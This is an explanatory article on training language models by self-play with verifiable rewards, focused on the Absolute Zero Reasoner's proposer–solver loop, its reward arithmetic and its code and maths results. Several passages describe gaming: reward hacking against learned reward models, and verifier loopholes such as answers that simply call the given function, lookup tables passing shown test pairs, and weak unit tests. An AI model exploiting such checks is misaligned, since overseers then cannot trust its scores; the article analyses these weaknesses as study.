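# Self-play with verifiable rewards as a way to train models without human-labelled data

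## What is self-play with verifiable rewards, and where did it come from?

Self-play with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems that the model itself writes, without human-labelled answers. The model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a problem, such as predicting what a short Python program will output for a given input, and the solver makes several attempts at it. A verifier, which is a separate program such as a Python interpreter or the Lean proof checker, marks each attempt right or wrong by fixed rules. The training procedure turns these marks into rewards for both roles.

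Self-play with verifiable rewards combines two older ideas. One is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the technique behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. It normally uses problems that people have collected. The other is self-play, which programs have used to learn Go and chess by playing against themselves.

### How a reward changes a model

A language model takes a prompt x and assigns a probability to every possible answer y. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy and write it π(y | x). The policy depends on the model's weights, θ. A reward is a number assigned to an answer, in the simplest case 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training changes θ to raise the average reward of the answers the model samples.

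Nobody can differentiate a Python interpreter, so the usual trick of following the error back through the whole system fails at the verifier. Policy-gradient methods get round this. They use the reward only as a number and take derivatives only of the model's own probabilities. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, puts the whole family of methods in one line, which in slightly simpler notation reads:

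Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

The gradient on the right is the direction in which to move the weights to make answer y more likely. The advantage, A, measures how much better the answer did than expected. The step makes the answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If A is zero, the weights don't change.

The expected level, or baseline, matters because raw rewards give very noisy updates. Subtracting a baseline cuts the noise without changing the average direction of the step. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard method for language models until about 2024, estimated the baseline with an additional network about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did away with that network. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of G answers to the same question and uses their average reward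 as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at a problem, and the verifier gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Right attempts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
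|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets a large push up and each failure gets a small push down. In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean, so the formula divides zero by zero and is undefined. Standard implementations set the advantage to zero in these cases, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, so the eight attempts use computing time but the reward changes no weights. Some set-ups add a separate penalty that keeps the model close to a reference copy, and *ExTra* (2026) shows that when all the rewards are equal, only this penalty still changes the weights.

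Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update on one problem equals the standard deviation of the marks multiplied by a contrast between the average right attempt and the average wrong one. The standard deviation column above therefore also gives the strength of the update, which peaks when half the attempts are right. They call a group "silent" if its attempts are all right or all wrong. If the verifier accepts a true share p of the solver's attempts, a group of G attempts is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, that probability is under 1% for a problem the solver gets right half the time, and about 66% for one it gets right 5% or 95% of the time.

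These losses are large on real data. For Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups give no signal when each group has eight attempts. Sampling more attempts helps, but recovering 95% of the signal that a very large group would give takes 11 attempts for a problem the model solves half the time and 69 for one it solves 5% of the time.

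All of this comes from comparing attempts only with one another, and it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in general. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group mean with a fixed threshold, so that every right attempt scores +1 and every wrong one −1, and even a group of eight failures changes the weights. But with no success to copy, that update can only make the model less likely to repeat what it tried. Under the group comparison, a useful problem is one that the solver sometimes gets right. A fixed collection has fewer of these left as the solver learns to solve them every time, but a proposer can generate more.

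### What each training signal takes from people

Self-play is the latest of four ways to define a good answer when training a language model. The four ways differ in what people have to supply.

| Training signal | What people supply | What scores an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning) | Problems, worked reasoning and answers | Nothing: the model imitates the reference text |
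| Preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback) | Prompts, and judgements of which of several answers is better | A reward model that has learned from those judgements |
| RLVR on collected problems | Problems, with reference answers or tests | A verifier |
| Self-play with verifiable rewards | No problems or answers; people still supply the verifier, the proposer's instructions and the text behind the base model | A verifier |

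Demonstrations require the most human work per problem. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) define supervised fine-tuning as training on triples of a question, a chain of reasoning and a correct answer, written by human experts or a stronger AI model. Training makes the model more likely to produce the given reasoning and answer. They point out that the most capable models have no stronger model to copy from, and that expert writing is slow to scale.

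Preferences are easier to collect, and they cover questions that have no single right answer. Lambert gives the example of explaining opportunity cost in economics, where one has to judge clarity and helpfulness as well as accuracy. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a neural network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Its training loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the score and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The language model then trains against those scores. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, hard optimization produces answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. GRPO was first used with this kind of learned reward model. *DeepSeekMath* applied it to about 144,000 maths questions, with 64 sampled answers to each. It also tried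 retraining the reward model as the policy changed, which a Python interpreter doesn't need, because an old reward model might no longer score the new answers well enough.

RLVR replaces the reward model with a fixed check. If the question is what the primes below 20 add up to, a few lines of code extract the final answer from the model's text and compare it with 77. For code, the check is often a set of unit tests, which run the model's program on known inputs. The Tülu 3 team, which included Lambert, coined the name in 2024. They had meant to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, but changed the name because some tasks have many correct solutions and need only a function that can recognise one. This is important for self-play because a proposer can set a problem without knowing its solution, provided that a program can tell whether a solution works.

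RLVR still relies on people to supply the problems, along with their answers or tests. Zhao and colleagues give two reasons for wanting to remove this reliance. High-quality problems are scarce and expensive to write, and a system that had outgrown human ability might learn little from human problems. The second reason is speculative, but the expense is already a problem. The count of silent groups suggests that it is worse than it looks, since much of a carefully built collection can be too easy or too hard for the model in training.

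Self-play removes the need for a list of problems to train on. In this literature, "zero data" means no collected problems and no labelled answers. Training still starts from a base model, which has already been pretrained on a vast amount of human text and code.

The method depends on the verifier, so the word needs a strict meaning. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "verifier" only for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness and "judge" for learned or prompted evaluators without one. A verifier in this sense is a program that decides by fixed rules, and its guarantee covers only what those rules check. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so an accepted proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. A test suite for a Fibonacci function might check only that inputs 0, 1 and 10 give 0, 1 and 55. A function that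 returned those three values correctly and wrong answers for every other input would pass. The survey ranks the available signals from formal verifiers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom, and reports that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows the same order.

### From board games to invented problems

Go was hard for programmers because nobody found good rules of thumb for it. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), programs had to learn the game, at first from databases of human games and later from self-play. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion, trained on expert moves and then on games against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten the champion.

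*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then removed most of what was specific to Go. Its program, AlphaZero, has one neural network that takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. A tree search uses the network to choose the moves for both sides. When the game ends, the final position is scored by the rules: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network so that its forecast is closer to the actual result and its move probabilities are closer to the search's preferences, and the next games use the new weights. Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, in four hours. In a match of 100 games, it won 28 and drew the rest. The four-hour figure somewhat understates the computing involved, since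 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated games while another 64 trained the network.

In chess, the rules serve as the verifier and also supply the problems. Each position is a new problem in choosing a move, and legal play from the opening can reach about 10^47 positions, by the estimate in *Learning to Play*. The difficulty also adjusts automatically. Early on both sides move at random, and whenever the player improves, so does the opponent, because they are the same network. A decisive game has a winner and a loser, so self-play keeps producing the contrast that eight identical marks lack.

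In board-game self-play, the rules lead from the opening position to new positions to learn from, and the opponent improves along with the player. A language model training on code or maths has neither advantage. Python's rules determine what a given program outputs, but they don't generate worthwhile programming questions, and most programs that are easy to write are trivial to predict. A maths problem stays equally hard as the solver improves, until the solver always gets it right and the gradient disappears. The model therefore has to write its own problems, which the verifier must be able to check, at a difficulty where some attempts succeed and others fail.

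Jürgen Schmidhuber began working on machines that set their own problems in the 1990s. His early agents earned a reward for improving their predictions of the world, so they sought out things they could not yet predict but could learn to predict. A system he built between 1997 and 2002 closely resembles the present method. Two modules proposed programs to run as experiments and bet reward on the outcome. If the opposing module accepted the bet, the system ran the program and transferred the reward from the loser to the winner.

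Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, turned the idea into a general procedure that searches for a new task paired with a change to the solver. The pair counts only if the old solver fails the task and the changed solver passes both it and every earlier task. Each task comes with its own deterministic check. The search takes the simplest pair it can find, adds it to the repertoire and starts again. Schmidhuber warned that a run of easy tasks can hold up progress on hard ones, and that practice on self-made tasks may not help with tasks that come from outside, or may even slow progress on them. He called for theory and experiments on when it helps. For language models, it is still an open question whether practice on self-written problems raises scores on problems that people wrote.

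The split into two roles took a very clean form in work by Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*. Two versions of an agent, Alice and Bob, take turns in the same environment, such as a maze with a key, a door and a light switch. Alice acts for a while and stops. Bob must then either undo what she did or, in environments that can be reset, repeat it. If t(Alice) and t(Bob) are the times they take and γ is a scaling constant, the rewards are:

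Bob: −γ · t(Bob)

Alice: γ · max(0, t(Bob) − t(Alice))

Bob earns more reward the faster he finishes. Alice earns more when Bob is slow but loses reward for her own time, so her best choice is the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. As Bob learns that task, it stops earning her reward and she has to choose another. In the repeat version, the task certainly has a solution because Alice has just carried it out, whereas a maths question written by a language model might not have one.

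In a test on a corridor of 25 positions, an Alice who moved at random helped Bob at first but later held him back, because he never saw a long trip. When Alice learned too, she set short trips early and longer ones as training went on. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also argue that if neither player can improve further, Bob must know the fastest route between any two states. Their argument assumes a finite, deterministic world and a policy stored as a lookup table, conditions that a language model does not meet. Other researchers had already suggested that the scheme was inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that instability would require a sudden jump in Bob's behaviour, which they considered unlikely in practice. Outside the corridor test, the agent still trained on a target task with an external reward, and self-play reduced the number of such episodes it needed.

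Alice and Bob had the same architecture but separate weights. Some language-model systems also use separate weights for the two roles, while others share them. The Absolute Zero Reasoner, which Zhao and colleagues say they modelled on AlphaZero, uses one set of weights and switches roles by prompt. In other systems, the proposer and the solver start as two copies of the same base model and are then trained separately. Both designs count as self-play because no stronger model supplies the problems or the answers. With shared weights, however, every update that changes how the model writes problems also changes how it solves them.

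## How does one model write and solve its own problems?

The Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), which Zhao and colleagues released in May 2025 and presented at the NeurIPS conference that year, is a complete example of the method. Its problems are all questions about short Python programs. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored slightly higher, averaged over code and maths tests, than similar models trained on thousands of human-collected problems.

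AZR builds every problem from a triplet: a program p, an input i, and the output o that the program returns for that input. Take this program, which adds up the items in a list that are greater than k:

```python
def f(items, k):
    return sum(x for x in items if x > k)
```

For the list [3, 8, 5] and k = 4, the program skips the 3 and adds 8 and 5, so the output is 13. The proposer writes only the program and the input, and Python runs the program on that input to get the 13.

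Because the model doesn't have to supply the answers, it can write problems it cannot yet solve, such as predicting the final order of a list after a loop has rearranged it fifty times. If it did supply the answers, its mistakes would be treated as correct answers in training.

### Three tasks from one program

Hiding a different part of the triplet gives a different task. Zhao and colleagues call the three tasks deduction, abduction and induction.

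| Task | What the solver sees | What the solver must write | How Python checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input [3, 8, 5], 4 | The output | Compares the answer with 13 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 13 | An input | Runs the program on that input and compares the result with 13 |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short message | A program | Runs the solver's program on the inputs, including some the solver has not seen, and compares the outputs |

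In the deduction task, a solver that overlooks the condition adds up all three numbers, answers 16 and fails. The check compares Python values rather than text, so a set passes with its elements in any order. In the check that Zhao and colleagues print, Python loads the program and then evaluates the solver's answer as an expression, so "8 + 5" would pass as well as "13". An answer that just called f on the given input would also pass, unless another part of the system blocks it.

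The abduction task has many right answers. The original input, [3, 8, 5] with k = 4, gives 13, but so do [6, 7] with k = 1 and [13] with k = 0. The list [13] with k = 13 fails because 13 is not greater than itself, so the sum is 0. AZR runs the program on the solver's input and accepts any input that yields the stored output, because comparing it with the original input would wrongly reject answers such as [6, 7] with k = 1.

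In an example from the AZR paper, the program searches a list for a run of numbers that adds up to a target, and the solver has to find an input that makes the program return 1. The solver tries [1, 2] with a target of 1, traces the program, sees that it finds no match, and tries other lists. It eventually finds [2, −1, 1], which works but is not the input the proposer wrote. The abduction task is meant to practise this kind of trial and error. The rule also lets the solver give the easiest input that works. For the sum program, finding [13] with k = 0 takes very little reasoning, however complicated the original list was.

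The induction task needs more preparation, because one input and output would fit any number of programs. The proposer receives an existing program, writes several inputs for it (ten in the published example) and adds a message to help the solver. Python computes the outputs. The solver then sees half of the pairs and the message, and has to write a program that also works for the hidden pairs. Six pairs are enough to show this for the sum program:

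| Input | Output | Shown to the solver? |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 8, 5], k = 4 | 13 | Yes |
| [1, 2], k = 5 | 0 | Yes |
| [10, 4], k = 4 | 10 | Yes |
| [7, 7, 2], k = 6 | 14 | No |
| [−1, 3], k = −2 | 2 | No |
| [], k = 3 | 0 | No |

The message might read "add up some of the items; k decides which". A solver could pass the three shown pairs with a program that stores them and returns 13, 0 or 10. That program would fail the hidden pairs, because its stored table has no entry for [7, 7, 2]. The third pair rules out a program that adds items greater than or equal to k, because that would return 14. But a program that adds every item of at least k + 1 passes all six tests and still differs from the original on a list containing 4.5.

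Nothing checks the message itself, so a misleading one can enter training as long as the inputs run. The only deterrent is that the proposer gets no reward if the solver never succeeds.

All three tasks seem to help. When Zhao and colleagues left out induction, the average score of their 7B base model fell by three points, and when they trained on deduction alone, it fell by three and a half. They also tried a fourth task, in which the solver had to name the error a faulty program would raise, but dropped it because it took more computing and made no noticeable difference to the test scores.

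### What the training maximises

Zhao and colleagues express the aim of training as a single quantity. In slightly simpler notation, the procedure looks for weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[ r_propose(τ) + λ · r_solve(y, y*) ]

E stands for the average over many passes through the loop. In each pass, the model reads some earlier problems and writes a proposal τ, here the sum program with its input. Python turns the proposal into a question x and a reference answer y*. For deduction, x is the program with the input [3, 8, 5] and 4, and y* is 13. The same model then reads x and writes an answer y.

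The solver's reward, r_solve, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To calculate the proposer's reward, r_propose, AZR samples several answers to the new problem (eight in the published runs) and finds the solve rate, the fraction that are right. The reward is 1 minus the solve rate, or 0 if every attempt fails. If the solver gets the sum problem right in 3 of 8 attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. If the solver is right every time, the proposer's reward is 0. The constant λ sets how much solving counts relative to proposing.

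θ affects the problems as well as the answers, unlike in ordinary RLVR. For example, an update that makes the model better at tracing loops changes which loop problems are hard for it, and therefore the reward it can get for writing them.

The two rewards also partly conflict. A harder problem, as long as it is still solvable, earns the proposer a higher reward and the solver a lower one. Zhao and colleagues observed that when one role's rewards rose during training, the other's often fell. Unlike in chess, the rewards are not fully opposed, because neither role earns anything when a problem is impossible.

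The paper's abstract describes a model that proposes tasks that "maximize its own learning progress". The reward measures how hard a problem is for the solver now, as a stand-in for that progress. AZR never tests whether the solver has improved after practising on a particular problem.

### Starting from one function

The loop needs earlier problems to show to the proposer, but there are none at the beginning. AZR therefore starts with one triplet, built on the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues say the base model can also start the loop without this triplet, and that they included it to show that the system could be seeded with existing programs.

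Before training changes its weights, the base model writes new programs and inputs, using the same instructions it will have during training. Python runs them, and the valid ones become examples for the next batch. This continues until there are four batches' worth of triplets, or 256 with the published batch size of 64.

AZR keeps a separate buffer of problems for each task. The deduction and abduction buffers both begin with the 256 seed triplets. To start the induction buffer, AZR picks programs from the seed set and has the model write inputs and a message for each. After that, every valid new problem goes into the buffer for its task. The sum problem would go into the deduction buffer if the model wrote it as a deduction problem. Its program could later appear in an induction problem, because the induction proposer draws programs from the deduction and abduction buffers.

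A valid problem enters a buffer regardless of its reward. The buffers therefore include problems that were too easy when the model wrote them and problems that the solver never solved, and both kinds can later serve as examples.

Better starting material did little to improve the results. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues filled the initial buffer with programs from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises written by people. Coding scores were higher at first but levelled off at about the same point as in the normal set-up, and maths scores were lower.

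### From examples to a valid problem

At the start of each step of the main loop, the procedure for a deduction or abduction problem picks six triplets at random from that task's buffer, with equal probability, and puts them in the prompt. The model is instructed to write something different from these examples. In a run with a fixed prompt and no earlier problems, average scores were about five points lower in maths and one point lower in code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the changing examples help the model cover more kinds of problem. They also tried favouring recent examples, but saw signs of possible collapse and went back to equal probabilities.

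The prompt also requires a function named f that has at least one parameter, returns a value and finishes within ten seconds. The problem should need many steps of reasoning and is "meant to be an I.Q. test". The prompt lists trees, heaps, recursion and dynamic programming as ways to make a problem hard. The sum program is a poor proposal by these standards, since it makes a single pass through a list. In the published prompts, the difficulty criteria for deduction and abduction appear to be swapped. The deduction prompt refers to predicting the input, and the abduction prompt to predicting the output.

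Python then runs the proposed program, and the task filter applies three tests:

1. The program must run on its input without an error and return something.
2. It must not use any of the barred packages.
3. It must give the same output on two runs.

The sum program passes all three tests because it returns 13, imports nothing and returns 13 again. For an induction problem, the first and third tests apply to every input the proposer wrote, and the whole problem is rejected if any input fails.

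The list of barred packages is mainly for safety, since the system runs code that no person has read. It includes `subprocess`, which can start other programs, and `os.environ`, which gives access to the machine's settings. Other packages are barred because they would make problems hard to check or solve. `random` and `time` could make a program's output change between runs. `hashlib` and `bcrypt` compute scrambled codes designed to be impossible to reverse, so nobody could solve an abduction problem based on them. The proposer's prompt includes the list and an instruction not to use the words even in comments.

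The third test matters because AZR stores one output as the right answer. If a program could return either 13 or 14, the solver might predict 14 with sound reasoning and still fail. A deterministic program must give the same output every time it runs on any given input. To save computing, AZR checks only two runs on the proposed input.

Running a program twice catches many whose output varies. For example, a function that adds 1 to a global counter and returns the total fails because it returns 1, then 2. But the published test makes both calls within one script, so it could miss some faulty programs. Python normally chooses a new random seed for hashing text strings each time the interpreter starts and keeps it until the interpreter stops. A program that returns the hash of a word could therefore pass the test and give a different output after the interpreter restarts.

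The filter doesn't check whether a problem is hard or interesting, so the identity function would pass. Zhao and colleagues tried to get harder problems by making the model build new programs out of one to three old ones. The model often wrote a program that called an old one and returned its result unchanged, so the "new" problem was no harder than the old one. They found no improvement over the simpler method.

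Zhao and colleagues also tried making the problems harder by removing hints. Proposers often write comments that explain what a program does, such as "add up the items above k" next to the sum. Removing all comments and docstrings significantly lowered performance. The researchers think that the comments work as messages from the proposer to the solver and make some otherwise impossible problems solvable. Some programs also gave away the answer in a global variable, such as `total = 13` above the function. Removing global variables lowered performance as well, perhaps because the proposer then received rewards for programs that differed from the ones it had written. The final system removes comments and global variables from the seed programs but keeps them in later programs.

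### Solving the batch and handing out rewards

The problems that pass the filter go to the solver. If too few are valid, the procedure fills the batch with older problems from the buffer, which keeps the amount of practice steady. For example, if 50 of 64 proposed deduction problems are valid, the solver gets those 50 and 14 older deduction problems drawn at random.

For the weight update, AZR adds penalties to the basic rewards. A response with a formatting error gets −1, and a well-formatted but wrong response gets −0.5. A proposer's response counts as wrong if its problem fails the filter.

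| Response | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Badly formatted | −1 | −1 |
| Well formatted, but invalid or wrong | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Valid problem, or right answer | 1 − solve rate, or 0 if the solver never succeeds | 1 |

The formatting rules, which come from DeepSeek R1, require the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The program needs these markers to find the code to run or the answer to compare. Under the penalties, a valid problem that the model can't solve scores 0, which is still better than the −0.5 for a problem that doesn't run.

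In one small reproduction, the proposer's reward depended partly on format. Wingard's *reproducing absolute zero* describes how three people spent about five days rebuilding the method with a 3-billion-parameter model. To save time, they replaced general Python functions with one narrow family of modular arithmetic problems, and adjusted the numbers until the model could solve about a quarter of the starting problems. A program first checked the format of each proposed problem. Only well-formatted problems went on to the solver, whose results determined the rest of the proposer's reward. If the format was wrong, the solver received a problem prepared in advance.

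The proposer didn't learn the format until step 180. At that point its reward rose from below zero to about zero, while the solver's accuracy on held-out problems dropped. Over the 200 epochs of the run, the solver's accuracy rose by about ten percentage points. But for most of that time the solver seems to have practised largely on the prepared problems, so the gain is weak evidence that self-written ones help. Wingard suspects that learning to format proposals made the model worse at formatting or solving the held-out problems, and that it might have recovered in a longer run. If so, training one role interfered with the other through their shared weights.

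### Six baselines and one update

AZR trains on a single attempt per problem and compares it with attempts at other problems in the same batch, whereas GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem. AZR uses the eight attempts that measure the solve rate to score the proposer.

Rewards are compared separately for each combination of task and role, so three tasks and two roles give six groups. The advantage formula is the same as GRPO's, but it uses the mean and standard deviation of the sample's own group.

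Zhao and colleagues call this Task-Relative REINFORCE++, after REINFORCE++, an existing algorithm that uses one baseline for the entire batch. Suppose the average reward is 0.2 for proposals, 0.6 for solver attempts, and 0.4 for the two combined. With a single baseline, the update would make the model less likely to write a proposal with a reward of 0.3, even though that proposal is better than average. With a separate baseline for proposals, it gets a positive advantage.

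Suppose the deduction proposals in the sum problem's batch have a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The sum problem earned 0.625, so its advantage is (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.3 = +1.25, and the update makes the model more likely to write similar problems. For the solver, suppose 40 of 64 deduction attempts are right, 20 are wrong and 4 are badly formatted. Their mean reward is 0.41 and the standard deviation is 0.77.

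| Solver's answer to the sum problem | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | +0.77 |
| 16 | −0.5 | −1.17 |
| No readable answer | −1 | −1.81 |

An answer of 13 gets +0.77 regardless of the problem's difficulty. So a problem that the solver always gets right, which produces no gradient under GRPO, still changes the weights a little. Over many samples these changes cancel out, because every answer the model might give to that problem is reinforced equally, and the model cannot make all of its answers more likely at once. Very easy problems, and problems the model always fails in the same way, therefore add noise but teach it nothing on average.

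Measuring the solve rate takes a lot of compute. A full step has 64 responses for each of the six groups, or 384 in total, and half of them are proposals. If all 192 proposals are valid, scoring them takes another 1,536 attempts. About 80% of the responses the model writes in such a step therefore only measure how hard the new problems are.

The update then uses all six groups to change one set of weights. It follows the clipped form of PPO, which limits how far a single update can raise or lower the probability of each piece of text. AZR leaves out the penalty that many systems use to keep the trained model close to the base model. The published runs lasted 500 steps, enough for up to 96,000 proposals.

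### Which steps follow fixed rules

The interpreter and the model take turns, and chance plays a part as well.

| Step | What determines the result |
|---|---|
| Draw earlier problems as examples | A random draw from a buffer that the model has filled |
| Write a program and an input | The model |
| Run the program to get the output | Python |
| Apply the filter | Fixed rules |
| Answer the question | The model |
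| Check the answer | Python |
| Score the proposer | Fixed arithmetic on the results of eight sampled attempts |
| Update the weights | Fixed arithmetic on the rewards and the model's own probabilities |

Python's steps are deterministic, except in the rare case where a nondeterministic program passes the two-run test. For [3, 8, 5] and k = 4, the sum program returns 13, so an answer of 16 is wrong no matter which model wrote the program or gave the answer.

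The proposer's reward is less reliable than the solver's, even though both are based on the same marks. Python marks each of the eight attempts by a fixed rule, but the attempts themselves depend partly on luck and partly on how strong the solver is. If the solver has a 3 in 8 chance of getting the sum problem right on each attempt, it will get exactly three of the eight right only 28% of the time. About 2% of the time it will get none right, and the proposer will earn nothing for a problem that could have earned it 0.625.

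## How much do models improve on code and maths tests?

Zhao and colleagues tested AZR on nine human-written problem sets, three in programming and six in maths. Their best 7B model's average score rose from 40.2% to 50.4% after it trained only on its own puzzles. The best comparison model, which had trained on about 57,000 human-collected problems, averaged 48.6%. Outside researchers have mostly found gains too, but usually smaller.

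The two main runs started from Qwen2.5-7B, a general base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a version with extra pretraining on code. Each model answered every problem once by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next piece of text. The coder model's scores, in per cent, were:

| Test | What it asks for | Before self-play | After |
|---|---|---|---|
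| HumanEval+ | A Python function, from a detailed description | 80.5 | 83.5 |
| MBPP+ | A Python function, usually from one line | 69.3 | 69.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programs for recent coding problems | 19.9 | 31.7 |
| AIME 2024 | Hard US school competition problems | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | The same competition a year later | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| AMC 2023 | Problems from the easier contest that leads to AIME | 40.0 | 57.5 |
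| MATH500 | 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Minerva | Quantitative science and maths problems | 17.3 | 36.4 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad-level problems | 21.9 | 38.2 |

The code average rose by 5.0 points, from 56.6 to 61.6, and the maths average by 15.2, from 23.9 to 39.1. The model therefore improved three times as much in maths as in programming, though it practised only on Python. Almost four-fifths of the programming gain came from LiveCodeBench. *Review Beats Planning* (2026), a code-generation study that uses both other tests, lists 164 problems in HumanEval+ and 378 in MBPP+, so self-play gave the model five more right answers on HumanEval+ and one more on MBPP+.

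### Against training on human problems

The comparison covers ten other 7B models, trained on from 2,000 LeetCode exercises to 484,000 maths and code problems. AZR's coder model came first overall by 1.8 points and first in code by 0.3. Two more right answers on HumanEval+ would have put the runner-up ahead in code. In maths, three of the four models that had trained mainly on maths beat AZR, the best of them scoring 45.8.

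The coder model's overall lead also depends on how Zhao and colleagues average the scores. They take the mean of the code average and the maths average, so each code test counts twice as much as each maths test. If all nine tests count equally, AZR's coder model scores 46.6 and the best comparison model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scores 46.3.

Those two models also had different starting points. Open-Reasoner-Zero began from the general base model and AZR's winner from the coder model. It is fairer to compare models that started from the same weights:

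| Training | Human-collected problems | Code | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | |
| None | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 in maths | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| AZR | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 in maths and science | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| **From Qwen2.5-Coder-7B** | | | | |
| None | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| AceCoder, rule-based reward | 22,000 in code | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
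| AZR | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

From the general base, self-play did about as well as training on 8,500 human-collected maths problems and worse than training on 57,000 problems in maths and science. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored slightly higher than AZR even in code, the only subject AZR practises. From the coder base, AZR beat AceCoder by six points. The comparison lacks a clear case of the coder base trained on a large maths collection. PRIME-Zero, which used the 484,000 problems, might be one, but the AZR paper lists PRIME-Zero's starting model as the coder base in one table and as a maths-specialised model in another.

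The most favourable comparison for AZR in Zhao and colleagues' paper is with Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which averages 46.7, almost exactly what AZR reached from the same base model. By their count, Alibaba trained its version on a million demonstrations and 150,000 reinforcement learning problems, while AZR used no collected problems.

### From code puzzles to maths

Zhao and colleagues present the maths gains as unusually strong transfer. Their two main AZR models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in maths, while six comparison models trained on human-collected code problems gained an average of 0.65 points.

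That average combines two very different groups. Four of the six models started from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which left little room for easy gains. The standard instruction-tuned version already scores 37.0 in maths, and three of the four models finished below that. The other two are AceCoder models, which started from the same coder base as AZR, at 23.9, and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. AZR's transfer is three to four times as large as theirs, compared with more than twenty times the average for all six.

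A gap that large may arise partly because tracing a program, like working through a long calculation, requires holding intermediate values and updating them in order. Zhao and colleagues saw the trained model record such values when predicting outputs. Its answers also grew longer during training, most of all on abduction tasks, which involve trial and error. But Zhao and colleagues did not train a model on tracing puzzles written by people, so we can't separate the effect of self-written problems from the effect of this kind of puzzle.

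Some of the gain may also come from learning to give a complete, readable answer, which base models often fail to do and instruction tuning usually fixes. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) later reran AZR in *SPICE* and tested OctoThinker-3B on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four choices per question. The model scored 3.5% before AZR training and 19.2% after it, while random guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores far below chance is probably failing to state a choice at all, so most of the improvement may not come from being better at science.

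### Larger models and other families

Larger coder models improved more than smaller ones. The table also includes the other base models. The averages for Qwen2.5-14B are calculated from its individual test scores.

| Base model | Overall before | Overall after | Code gain | Maths gain | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | +3.7 | +7.7 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | +5.0 | +15.2 | +10.2 |
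| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | +3.6 | +22.8 | +13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | +3.2 | +10.9 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.1 | 50.1 | +2.8 | +13.3 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | +3.1 | +3.4 | +3.2 |

The trend comes entirely from maths, and a low starting point exaggerates it. Before training, the 14B coder model scored 20.2 in maths, below the 7B model's 23.9, and solved none of the 60 AIME problems. Among the general base models, doubling the size added only one point to the overall gain. Final scores do rise with size, but three sizes of one model family are too few to establish a scaling law. On tests of predicting inputs and outputs, which closely resemble the training puzzles, the 7B and 14B coder models kept improving after step 200, while the 3B model levelled off.

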